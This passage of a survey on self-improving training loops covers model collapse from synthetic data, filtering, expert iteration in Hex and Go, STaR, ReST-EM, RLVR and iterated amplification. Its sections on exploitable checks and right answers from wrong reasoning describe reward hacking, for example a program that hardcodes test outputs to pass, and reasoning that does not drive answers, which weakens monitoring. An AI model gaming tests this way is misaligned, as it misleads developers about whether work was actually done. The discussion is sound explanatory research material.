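Suppose the true rule is y = 2x, but the synthetic data follow y = 3x. A regression on 99% real and 1% synthetic data, with the same spread of x in both, gives a slope of 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 3 = 2.01. More data in the same proportions won't bring the slope closer to 2, so the error stops falling at a floor, which Dohmatob and colleagues call strong collapse. The floor can be very low, though. With ample data, the squared error is proportional to the square of the synthetic share, so at 1% it is one ten-thousandth of what training on synthetic data alone would give. *A Tale of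 Tails* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, similarly described collapse as a change in how quickly models improve with more data, and also found that models can unlearn skills.

Their calculation covers one round of training and assumes that the synthetic data stay equally wrong however much data the developer adds. In a loop, each new model generates the next batch, which may be better than the last. Turgeman and Tirer analyse the bell-curve version, in which data accumulate and every new batch mixes real and synthetic points that the developer can't tell apart. They find that a fixed share of real data, however small, eventually brings the curve to the true distribution. The synthetic points improve as the fitted curve does.

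The share of real data can even fall towards zero, as long as it falls slowly. Whether the errors shrink to zero depends on the sum, over all rounds, of the real share in each batch multiplied by the batch's weight in the whole dataset. With equal batches, the weight in round t is roughly 1/t. A constant real share of 1% gives 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so the errors shrink to zero. If the real share falls as 1/t, the terms fall as 1/t², so the sum is finite and some error remains forever.

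The centre can take a long time to converge. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, it converges at the best possible rate, and doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the squared error. Above half, convergence slows, and at 90% the same recursion implies that halving the squared error takes about 32 times as many rounds.

Recording everything a model generates and discarding it from later training data may not always prevent these problems. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies a worst-case version in which a generator sees valid examples of an unknown language, mixed with its own earlier outputs, and must eventually produce only valid new items. If some fixed number of examples would be enough for every candidate language, the repeated outputs do no harm, because the generator can restrict what it produces at first and ignore repeats later.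 Under a weaker guarantee, where the number of examples needed depends on the language, the repeats can make success impossible, because the generator can't tell whether a repeated item is one of its own mistakes or a real example that it happened to guess.

### How accurate a filter has to be

The loops described so far train on whatever the model produces. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, examined how much selecting among outputs could help. They trained a network on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, then had it produce 50 candidate answers to each new problem. At a tolerance of 1%, at least one candidate was correct for 60.4% of problems, but the network's own probabilities didn't pick out the correct answers. When it chose the candidate to which it gave the highest probability, it was right only 19.2% of the time, slightly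 less than the 20.2% it scored by giving a single answer.

Feng and colleagues then worked out how reliable an outside filter must be. Their theorem covers a classifier with two classes that trains on unlimited synthetic labels. Let p be the proportion of wrong labels, φ the probability that the filter keeps a correct label, and ψ the probability that it keeps a wrong one. After filtering, the correct and wrong labels stand in the ratio (1 − p)φ to pψ. Training succeeds if the correct ones are in the majority, which means that

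p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

Without a filter, φ and ψ are both 1, and training works with up to half of the labels wrong. A perfect filter has ψ = 0 and works at any error rate below 100%. Suppose 70% of the labels are wrong. A filter that keeps 80% of the correct labels (φ = 0.8) and 30% of the wrong ones (ψ = 0.3) is good enough, because it works with up to about 73% of the labels wrong. If it keeps 40% of the wrong ones, that limit drops to 67% and the classifier learns the opposite of the truth.

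A fairly weak filter can therefore rescue a poor generator. It doesn't have to supply correct labels, only favour them strongly enough. The sudden switch from complete success to complete failure depends on unlimited data and a filter that judges each example independently. A filter that always accepts the same kind of mistake could teach the model that mistake, even if the filter's average accuracy were high enough. In news-summarisation experiments, Feng and colleagues found that a stronger model isn't necessarily a better filter. Summaries by Llama-2 made better training data when Llama-2 selected them than when the newer Llama-3 did.

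### Where repeated filtering leads

A filter that helps once may not keep helping. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a regression model that repeatedly generates data, passes them through a fixed filter and retrains on what remains. The filter accepts points that are close enough to its built-in estimate of the right answer. Yi and colleagues prove that, as the amount of accepted data grows, the model converges to that estimate, whether or not it is correct.

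For example, suppose the true value is 10, the filter's centre is 11, and each round moves the model halfway from its current estimate to the centre. A model that starts at 8 moves to 9.5, 10.25, 10.625 and 10.81, and approaches 11. Its error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds and then rises towards 1. A developer who stopped after two rounds would report a large improvement. A model that started at 10.5 would get worse from the first round. If the filter's centre were also 10, both models would converge to the true value.

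The filter in this model reduces random error by rejecting outlying points, which is why a slightly biased filter often helps at first. It also pulls every round in the same direction, unlike unfiltered resampling. Without that pull, a larger sample can stop errors from growing but can't undo existing ones.

Yi and colleagues tested retraining with and without a filter on images of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own outputs, keeping the 10% for each digit that a second network rated most realistic. On a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, the generator reached 21.17, compared with 17.56 for one trained on all 60,000 real images. Unfiltered retraining made the images much worse. But the best filter had been trained on the 60,000 real images, so the loop gave the generator information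 that was not in its original 500. With filters trained on fewer images, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

In another experiment, a small language model summarised news articles and was retrained on the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Its scores rose and then levelled off over 15 rounds. A version retrained on unfiltered summaries neither improved nor collapsed in that time.

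A stricter filter does not always improve the model. In Yi and colleagues' model, strictness changes how fast the loop converges but not what it converges to. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, study a filter that accepts any answer within a distance δ of the true one. They find that the first model's error shrinks quickly over repeated rounds only if δ is small compared with the random variation in the model's answers. If the answers hardly vary, the filter mostly accepts answers where the model was already nearly right, and retraining on them changes little. But a smaller δ also leaves fewer examples, so a very strict filter can increase the error, particularly if the developer updates only some of the model's parameters.

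A filter can also reduce variety, even with unlimited data. Suppose a model gives two good answers equally often, and a filter accepts one 90% of the time and the other 80% of the time. Each round of training on the accepted answers multiplies the ratio between them by 9/8. After 20 rounds the favoured answer makes up 91% of the outputs, and after 40 rounds 99%. According to Yi and colleagues, Ferbach and colleagues (2024) prove a general result of this kind for data that people curate by preference. The model ends up producing only the outputs with the highest reward, which maximises its average reward but collapses its diversity. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) identifies a related danger when an organisation trains its filter on a narrow slice of the data, such as one hospital's patients. The filter then rejects good examples of anything outside that slice.

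More encouraging results often assume a better filter. According to Yi and colleagues, *Escaping Collapse* (Amin and colleagues, 2025) depends on a reliable, fixed measure of quality.

### Loops that select their data

Most self-improving loops train on selected outputs, and Yang and colleagues list data selection as one of the four main stages of such loops. A proof that unselected resampling ruins a model therefore doesn't show that a self-improving loop will do the same. Resampling also counts as a failure if it loses any part of the original distribution, whereas a loop that teaches arithmetic should eliminate wrong answers the original model gave.

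The loss of rare outputs does carry over to training on filtered outputs, because distillation always uses a finite sample. If a model solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts and the developer samples a hundred, there is a 90% chance that even a perfect filter will have nothing to keep. Accumulating data helps here too, because a solution from an earlier round stays in the training set after the model has stopped producing it.

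The convergence results apply only to filters that stay fixed while the model changes. In language-model training, an answer key or a set of software tests can meet that condition, but a majority vote can't, because it comes from the model and so provides no fixed centre for the model to converge to. Collapse under self-generated rewards has a different cause from collapse under resampling. Drawing a larger sample slows the loss of variety in resampling, but it wouldn't correct a mistaken majority.

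## Expert iteration: search and selection checked against outcomes

Expert iteration uses an external objective to find better outputs than the model gives at first and then trains the model on them. Researchers developed it for board games, where the rules determine who has won. A simpler version was later applied to language models, using a program that compares each answer with an answer key or runs tests on it.

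### The algorithm

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) tested the method on Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons. Black tries to connect the top and bottom edges, White the left and right edges, and exactly one can succeed.

The method uses a fast player and a slow one. The apprentice is a neural network that looks at a position and immediately gives each move a probability. The expert is a tree search, which tries out many continuations before choosing a move. Each round has four steps:

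1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a varied set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records how much it favours each move.
3. A new apprentice trains to predict the expert's preferences.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's next searches, which makes the expert stronger.

The search makes up the improvement step, and training the apprentice is distillation.

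The expert uses Monte Carlo tree search, which plays thousands of simulated games from the current position. For each move a in position s, it counts how often it has tried the move, n(s, a), and adds up the results, r(s, a). At each turn of a simulated game, it picks the move with the highest value of

r(s, a)/n(s, a) + c√[log n(s) / n(s, a)],

where n(s) is the number of visits to the position. The first term is the move's average result so far. The second is larger for moves that the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets how much that matters. When a simulation reaches a position that the search hasn't seen before, the program finishes the game with random moves, checks who won, and updates the record of every move that led there. After 10,000 simulations, it plays the move it has tried most often.

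The apprentice could simply learn to predict that move. Anthony and colleagues instead trained it to match the share of simulations that went to each move, which they call the tree-policy target. The loss for position s is

L = −Σ [n(s, a)/n(s)] log π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the apprentice's probability for move a and the sum runs over all moves. Suppose the search tries three moves 5,200, 4,500 and 300 times. The loss is lowest when the apprentice gives them probabilities of 52%, 45% and 3%. If the target were only the chosen move, training would push its probability towards 100% and treat the other two as equally bad, although one of them is nearly as good as the winner.

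Anthony and colleagues compared the two targets on 100,000 expert moves. Both networks failed to predict the expert's move about 47% of the time, but the one trained on the tree-policy target made less serious mistakes. It was about 50 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to winning roughly 57% of games against the other network.

The program guides the next search by adding a bonus of 100 × π(a|s)/[n(s, a) + 1] to each move's score. A move with a probability of 50% starts with a bonus of 50, which falls to 0.5 after 99 visits and 0.005 after 9,999. The apprentice therefore strongly influences which moves the search tries first, but the results of the simulated games gradually become the main influence.

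### Results in Hex

The experiments used a 9 × 9 board. Anthony and colleagues first trained a network to imitate plain tree search. After training on 400,000 positions, the network won 87 of 162 games against that search without searching itself. Distillation had therefore produced a network that played about as well in a single pass as the search did with 10,000 simulations per move.

They then used this network to guide the search, and the guided search won 97% of its games against plain search. Running the network doubled the time each search took, but doubling the number of simulations in a plain search raised its win rate only to 56%, so most of the gain must have come from the guidance rather than the extra computation.

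The 97% figure measures one improvement, from plain search to search guided by a network trained to imitate it. Anthony and colleagues then ran the full loop and later added a value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. Late in training, the apprentice alone could beat experts from earlier rounds, even though those experts used search.

The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0 when both used 10,000 simulations per move, and 59.3% when MoHex used 100,000. Versions of MoHex had won every Computer Games Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009, with the help of a hand-built theorem prover that ruled out bad moves. But MoHex 2.0, which was not available for the comparison, was about 250 Elo points stronger than 1.0 on a larger board, so Anthony and colleagues claimed only that their program was competitive with the best.

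Expert iteration learned stronger play faster than REINFORCE, a standard method that makes moves from winning games more probable and uses no search. Expert iteration worked best when the program kept training data from earlier rounds, although keeping all of it was only slightly better than keeping the most recent part.

### AlphaGo Zero

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues independently developed the same algorithm for AlphaGo Zero and published it the same year in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. One network gives both a probability p for each move and a value v, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The search usually evaluates a new position with the network's own v, so the search itself bootstraps. It doesn't finish its simulated games with random moves.

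After each game, training minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖².

Here z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost, and π is the share of the search that went to each move, adjusted by a setting that controls how varied the play is. The sum runs over the moves, and the last term penalizes large parameters.

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games, by 89 to 11. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professional players' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day.

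The larger version had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. That gap of 2,130 points is very large, since a player rated 200 points higher wins about 75% of the time. Distillation never caught up with the search, so the loop was still some way from the point where search would add nothing.

AlphaGo Zero also had a safeguard against bad updates. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the current best one, and it took over generating training games only if it won more than 55% of them. An equally strong network would pass this test by luck about 2% of the time. Anthony and colleagues didn't use such a test, which would have required too much computation for them; AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much in training as they did. Their program improved steadily without the test.

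A player that beats its predecessor hasn't necessarily improved overall, because it may have become worse against other styles of play. But Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the cycles earlier researchers had warned about.

### How game results correct mistaken values

The objective enters through z. Every finished game has a winner under the rules, and nothing the network learns can change who that is.

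Suppose the network gives a certain kind of position a value of +0.8, which means a 90% chance of winning, but the players who reach it win only 30 games out of 100. The average of z is then 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The average squared error (z − v)² is smallest when v equals that average, so training lowers the value towards −0.4. The search then spends less time on moves that lead to such positions, and the network learns to give those moves lower probabilities.

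Without the game result z, the network would learn to match only the search's evaluations, which are largely averages of the network's own values. The error might then never go away, as with the two states that lead only to each other. AlphaGo Zero's training games can't circle forever like this, because the program stops any game that reaches 722 moves and scores the board.

AlphaGo Zero's value target is the final outcome of the game, which puts it at the far end of Sutton's scale from learning from the next prediction to learning from the outcome. Its move target depends on current estimates, but less so near the end of a game, where the search can reach finished positions and score them under the rules. More accurate values for late positions then improve searches that start earlier in the game.

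The one exception was that, to save time, the program resigned when the search judged a game to be lost, so an overly pessimistic estimate could have caused the loss it predicted. Silver and colleagues turned off resignation in 10% of games and played them to the end. They used those games to set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resigned games could have been won.

Game results can only correct the values of positions that occur in play, and they only show how well the current players do from those positions. If neither side knows how to punish a bad move, the move will look good. AlphaGo Zero reduces this problem by adding random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, so it occasionally explores moves it would otherwise ignore. In Hex, the search formula made the expert try every available move at least once.

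### The analogy with the Bellman update

Q-learning looks one step ahead, takes the best estimated result, and stores it in a table. Expert iteration looks many steps ahead, favours the moves that do best, and trains a neural network to reproduce the result instead of storing it in a table. In both methods, the next lookahead starts from the improved estimates, so information about rewards gradually spreads from the situations where they occur to earlier ones. This is why Christiano and colleagues call expert iteration closely analogous to the Bellman update. They describe both as forms of dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by building on stored solutions to smaller ones.

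As with Q-learning, that replacement removes the guarantee of convergence. Expert iteration has been stable in practice, probably in part because it avoids the full deadly triad. AlphaGo Zero uses function approximation, but it trains its value estimates on actual game outcomes and samples training positions from its 500,000 most recent games, which resemble the games it is about to play.

### Sampling and checking in language models

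With a language model, repeated sampling usually replaces tree search. The model trains on the solutions that a checker accepts, as in the calculator loop, so the sampler and checker together serve as the expert.

An answer key covers only the training problems, whereas a Hex program can search from any position, including one in a real match, because it can always play simulated games to the end and see who wins. When a user asks a new question, there is no known answer to check against, so the model has to rely on what it has already learned.

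In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They showed it ten worked examples of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations and had it write out its reasoning for thousands more. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained the model on it, and repeated the process. Each round of training started from the original model to avoid overfitting, so only the training data changed between rounds.

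GPT-J's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 72.5%. A version trained to give answers without reasoning reached 60.0%, and GPT-3, about 30 times larger, reached 73.0% when trained the same way. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, the method reached only 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for training on answers alone. These scores are very low by today's standards, but the experiments established the basic procedure.

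### Expectation-maximisation

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, derived a similar loop from expectation-maximisation, a general statistical method. They call their version ReST-EM. Let r(x, y) be 1 if the checker accepts solution y to problem x, and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that the model passes the check is

P(x) = Σ p(y|x) r(x, y),

where p(y|x) is the model's probability of writing y and the sum runs over all possible solutions. There are far too many solutions to compute this directly, so the method works with a lower bound on its logarithm. For any probability distribution q over solutions,

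log P(x) ≥ Σ q(y) log r(x, y) − KL(q‖p).

The KL term, Σ q(y) log[q(y)/p(y|x)], measures how far q is from the model, and is zero if they are the same. Since log 0 is minus infinity, q must avoid every solution that the checker rejects. The method alternates between two steps:

- The E-step keeps the model fixed and chooses the q that makes the bound as high as possible. The answer is q(y) = p(y|x)r(x, y)/P(x), the same distribution that the calculator filter produced for 17 × 24.
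- The M-step keeps q fixed and changes the model to raise the bound. This means minimising −Σ q(y) log p(y|x), which is ordinary supervised training on the accepted solutions.

After the E-step, the bound equals log P(x), and the M-step can only raise it. For 17 × 24, the model starts with a 30% chance of answering 408, so the bound is log 0.30, or −1.20. If training raises that chance to 60%, the bound rises to −0.51, and the next E-step begins from there. With many problems, the guarantee applies only to the average of log P(x), so the model may still get worse at some of them.

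The guarantee also assumes that both steps are exact, but Singh and colleagues drew a limited number of samples and restarted from the original model each round. More importantly, the guarantee applies only to the probability of passing the checker on the training problems, not to how well the model does on new ones.

"Beyond Human Data" describes training Google's PaLM 2 models on 7,500 competition mathematics problems and, separately, on 2,342 programming problems. At most ten correct solutions to each problem were kept, so that easy problems wouldn't dominate. In mathematics, the largest model scored 41.9% on new problems after three rounds. A single round with three times as many samples reached only 40.3%, so repeating the loop helped more than collecting more data.

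In programming, most of the improvement came in the first round, and a second round made the model worse on new problems while its score on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the small set of training problems. Both rounds used the same tests to check the programs, so a fixed external objective wasn't enough to prevent the decline.

### Comparison with other reinforcement learning

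Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, compared expert iteration with other ways of learning from a checker. Their main alternative was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeatedly updates the model on its latest outputs and limits how far each update can move it. This table gives the accuracy of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters on two sets of word problems, GSM8K and SVAMP:

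| Method | GSM8K, after training on human solutions | GSM8K, without that training | SVAMP, without that training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48% | 3% | 5% |
| Expert iteration | 53% | 40% | 69% |
| PPO | 51% | 41% | 51% |

Havrilla and colleagues found that expert iteration did as well as PPO or better in most of their tests, despite being simpler. Rewarding correct intermediate steps as well as final answers brought no clear benefit. They think the algorithms performed similarly because none explored much beyond the solutions the model could already produce.

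Most developers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which is closer to PPO than to STaR. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the standard method for training on human preferences, with an automatic check in place of the learned model of those preferences. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such checks are one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. DeepSeek-R1, for example, received one reward for a correct final answer and another for following the required format (*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning*, 2026), and neither was based on the reasoning itself.

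A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of solutions to each problem and compares each solution's reward with the group's average. Suppose 4 of 16 solutions are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25, so correct solutions score +0.75 and wrong ones −0.25 (before the algorithm adjusts for the spread of the rewards). Training makes the correct solutions more probable and the wrong ones less probable. Expert iteration would train only on the four correct solutions, so the model would not learn from the wrong ones.

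### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A check on the final answer lets through more bad reasoning when the answer is easier to guess. Suppose a model reasons correctly on 40 out of 100 questions and guesses on the other 60. If each question has five options, it will guess about 12 correctly, so 12 of the 52 accepted solutions, or 23%, will contain bad reasoning. With two options, the figure is 30 out of 70, or 43%. In long addition, by contrast, a mistake in the working nearly always produces a wrong total.

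Zelikman and colleagues found that some of the accepted solutions to their multiple-choice questions simply asserted that the answer had the property the question asked for. In arithmetic, sampling more varied solutions produced more correct totals with incorrect working. After training on these, the model's working became meaningless and its progress stalled.

This problem is less severe in games than in mathematics, where no opponent looks for flaws in a solution. A bad move may win one game by luck, but AlphaGo Zero averages over many games, and its opponent can punish the mistake.

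Even if the written reasoning contains no errors, the model may not have used it to reach the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests, among other things, whether a separate model can work out the answer from the reasoning alone. It concludes that rewarding final answers isn't enough to ensure that the reasoning can be checked or that it affects the answer. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to monitor a model by reading its reasoning.

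### Problems the model never solves

If every attempt at a problem fails, expert iteration has no correct solutions to train on. GRPO learns nothing either, because every attempt's reward equals the average. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that problems at the edge of the model's ability, where it most needs new ways of reasoning, provide no training signal.

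Training on easier problems can help the model learn to solve harder ones. When Zelikman and colleagues taught GPT-J to add, it generally struggled with numbers of a given length until it had become good at numbers one digit shorter. They also tried a method they call rationalisation, in which they gave the model the correct answer as a hint on problems it had failed and asked it for reasoning that led there. They then removed the hint and trained on the result as if the model had solved the problem unaided. After one round with rationalisation, accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1% to 32%.

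Rationalisation also brings in outside information, but it uses the correct answer to help generate the solution, not only to check it. This can lead the model to work backwards from a known conclusion. In early experiments, Singh and colleagues found that rationalisation produced many more solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning, so they left it out.

Self-play mostly avoids the problem of having no training signal. Every game of Go has a winner, so even two players making random moves generate useful data, and the opponent improves at the same rate as the player. A fixed set of mathematics problems doesn't adjust to the model's ability, so a model that can't solve any of them at the start won't improve. Zelikman and colleagues couldn't get the loop started with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even for arithmetic.

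### Checks that can be exploited

The rules of Go define winning, so passing the check is the same as achieving the goal. But software tests only sample what a program should do. If the tests for a sorting program use three known lists, a program can pass by storing the sorted versions and returning the right one. A checker that only runs these tests will accept this program along with the ones that actually sort.

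Exploits are most dangerous on hard problems, because fewer correct programs are accepted alongside them. Suppose 1% of a model's programs exploit the tests. If another 50% solve the problem properly, about 2% of the accepted programs will be exploits. If only 0.1% solve it properly, about 91% of the accepted programs will be exploits. The bound from expectation-maximisation doesn't prevent this, since r(x, y) is 1 for any program that passes, so training will raise the chance of passing whether or not the programs solve the problem.

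*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* describes external verifiers as effective at preventing reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing the intended task. That is more plausible when the verifier checks a mathematics answer than when it runs a short list of software tests. Havrilla and colleagues raise a related concern about learned reward models, which are less reliable than an answer key. They suggest that PPO works better with such rewards because it penalises the model for moving far from where it started, a penalty that expert iteration lacks.

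### Do checked rewards teach new abilities?

Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve problems that it couldn't solve before, or only makes it more reliable on problems that it could already solve occasionally. Much of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability P, then

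pass@k = 1 − (1 − P)^k.

Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only the first.

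*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RLVR-trained models with their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, across several model families. The trained models did better when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models overtook them as k grew. The trained models' solutions were already among those the base models could produce. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what RLVR can achieve.

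Earlier results were mixed. Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM improved pass@k at every k they tested. Havrilla and colleagues also saw an improvement at k = 96, but most of their trained models ended up close to a model that had received only a little supervised training.

On the other side, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can create new abilities by improving simple skills until the model can combine them. For example, suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will complete all ten about once in 170,000 attempts, which is too rare for an ordinary test to detect. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model will solve the whole problem about 60% of the time. The paper also points to experiments on artificial tasks in which pass@k rose substantially after training. *Curriculum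 Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* likewise argues that the right sequence of training problems can take a model beyond its base model's limits.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with about 4 billion parameters, and tested it on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Training raised its accuracy on a single attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. With 256 attempts, the trained model had no advantage, solving 61.4% of the problems compared with 61.6% for the base model.

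They then ran the two models together. Wherever the models preferred different next tokens, the program used the trained model's choice, and everywhere else it sampled from the base model. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the combination recovered 90.5% of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy. Simpler explanations did much worse:

- Sharpening the base model's output, so that likely solutions became even likelier, gave no consistent improvement on these problems.
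- Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% of the gain.
- Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate the trained model's habit of rechecking its work, cut accuracy to 4.5%.

The trained model had apparently learned to make good choices at particular points, and those choices depended on the problem.

With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems. Its lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model fell just short of significance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model can keep the useful choices without losing so much variety. They don't claim that training created reasoning the base model could never have produced, and their experiment can't show that.

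Pass@k at large k has its own weakness, because it also counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses per problem would solve about 23% of the problems. Models don't guess at random, but Zhang and colleagues' base model averaged 9.4 different answers in 16 attempts, compared with 8.0 for the trained model. Some of the base model's recovery at large k may therefore come from trying more answers rather than from better reasoning.

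The dispute also depends on what counts as a new ability. A model that solves a problem once in 170,000 attempts can solve it in principle, but a user would reasonably say that it can't. RLVR can hardly teach a model solutions to which the base model gave zero probability, since the training only reinforces solutions that the model has produced. But an ability could also count as new if it lets the model solve problems that the base model would not have solved in any realistic number of attempts. The argument about combining skills shows how RLVR could teach such abilities, although Yue and colleagues' results suggest that it usually doesn't.

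Yue and colleagues found that a model could acquire new reasoning patterns by training on a stronger model's solutions. Those solutions can contain steps the weaker model would never have generated, whereas a checker can only accept or reject steps the weaker model has generated.

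## Iterated amplification: an objective contained in how a human decomposes questions

Expert iteration needs a way to recognise a correct answer. Nobody has a program that recognises a good plan for a city's transit system, and a person would struggle to judge one because it involves so many considerations. Waiting to see how the plan works out would take years. Iterated amplification relies instead on a person's ability to split a task into easier questions and combine the answers. The model learns from the combined answers and then helps the person with harder questions.

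### A weak overseer for a slightly smarter agent

Iterated amplification grew out of approval-directed bootstrapping, an idea Paul Christiano published in 2014. An approval-directed agent takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly. It works best with a very smart overseer, but such an overseer is hard to find for an agent that may become smarter than people.

Christiano's solution was to give the overseer more time. A weak agent that thinks for long enough can oversee a slightly smarter agent, which can then oversee one that is slightly smarter still, and so on.

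He describes this with a human called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. When Arthur proposes an action, a model trained on Hugh's past ratings predicts how Hugh would rate it. Sometimes Hugh rates the action himself, and his rating becomes new training data. While deciding on a rating, Hugh can ask Arthur for help. If Arthur has drafted a long contract, for example, Hugh might ask whether any other clause conflicts with the one on payment. Arthur's reply is also an action, so Hugh can rate that too, again with Arthur's help.

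At first Arthur helps little, and Hugh is effectively on his own. As Arthur improves, Hugh's ratings become better informed, and Arthur learns from the better ratings. This is bootstrapping in the sense used in temporal-difference learning, because the training targets depend partly on the current abilities of the agent being trained.

### Training on the answers of a human with assistants

Christiano and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm for answering questions. Amplify^H(X) is a system made up of the human H and several copies of the model X. To answer a question Q, H asks X a subquestion, uses the answer to choose the next one, and continues for a fixed number of steps. H then answers Q.

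*Capability amplification* (Paul Christiano, 2019), an essay first published in 2016, gives a simple example. Someone asks whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, and the model can't answer. The human asks it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams) and how much sugar (2 kilograms). The model could supply both figures but hadn't combined them, so the human compares them and answers that sugar is about six times more soluble.

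Training X this way could take millions of answers, far more than a person could provide. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second model, H′, to imitate what H does. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers some questions with X's help, and the program records every subquestion and final answer.
2. H′ trains on these records to predict H's next subquestion or answer.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
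4. X trains to give the answers from step 3 directly.

In the general loop, H′ and the copies of X form the improvement step, and step 4 is distillation. H′ should need much less data than X, because it only learns to split questions and combine answers. H′ must keep training throughout, because X's answers change and H responds differently to a sensible answer than to nonsense.

X trains only on the final answers, not on the subquestions, so it may learn to solve a problem in a completely different way from H, perhaps by recognising a pattern in the whole problem. Christiano and colleagues consider this important because solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient than considering it as a whole.

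### One question through two rounds

One of their tasks uses permutations, which rearrange a set of items. Suppose a permutation σ sends each number from 1 to 8 to the next one in this circle:

1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 6 → 3 → 8 → 5 → 1.

The question is σ⁵(1), the number reached by starting at 1 and applying σ five times. Following the arrows gives 3. H splits such questions with two rules:

σ^{2k}(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x)) and σ^{2k+1}(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x))).

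When H needs a single step, such as σ(6), the program looks up the answer to this primitive question in the list of arrows. Every other subquestion goes to X.

In the first round, X answers at random. To find σ⁵(1), H asks X for σ²(1) and gets, say, 8. H then asks for σ²(8), gets 2, looks up σ(2) = 6, and answers 6, which is wrong. But the same round also includes easier questions. For σ²(1), H looks up σ(1) = 4 and σ(4) = 7 and answers 7, without using X. H finds σ²(7) = 6 in the same way. X trains on all these answers and gets better at applying σ twice.

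By the second round, X can answer that σ²(1) = 7 and σ²(7) = 6. When σ⁵(1) comes up again, H gets both answers from X, looks up σ(6) = 3, and answers 3. X now trains to give that answer in one step. The earlier wrong answer has little lasting effect, because the program replaces each training example with a newer one after about ten uses. In the next round, H can use X's fifth powers to find tenth and eleventh powers.

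The real experiment used permutations of up to 64 items and powers up to 63, which take five levels of splitting. Training was continuous rather than in separate rounds. The program also kept changing the permutation, so X couldn't memorise answers such as σ⁵(1) = 3 and had to learn to work out powers of any permutation from its list of arrows.

### Results on five tasks

In all five tasks, a hand-written program took the place of H. This table shows how many times Christiano and colleagues called that program over the whole of training:

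| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k steps? | Go half the steps, then half again | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of this variable? | Look up its definition and evaluate the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the group of linked points containing x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask for its label | 20,000 |
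| Wildcard search | What do the values matching a pattern with blanks add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first step and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

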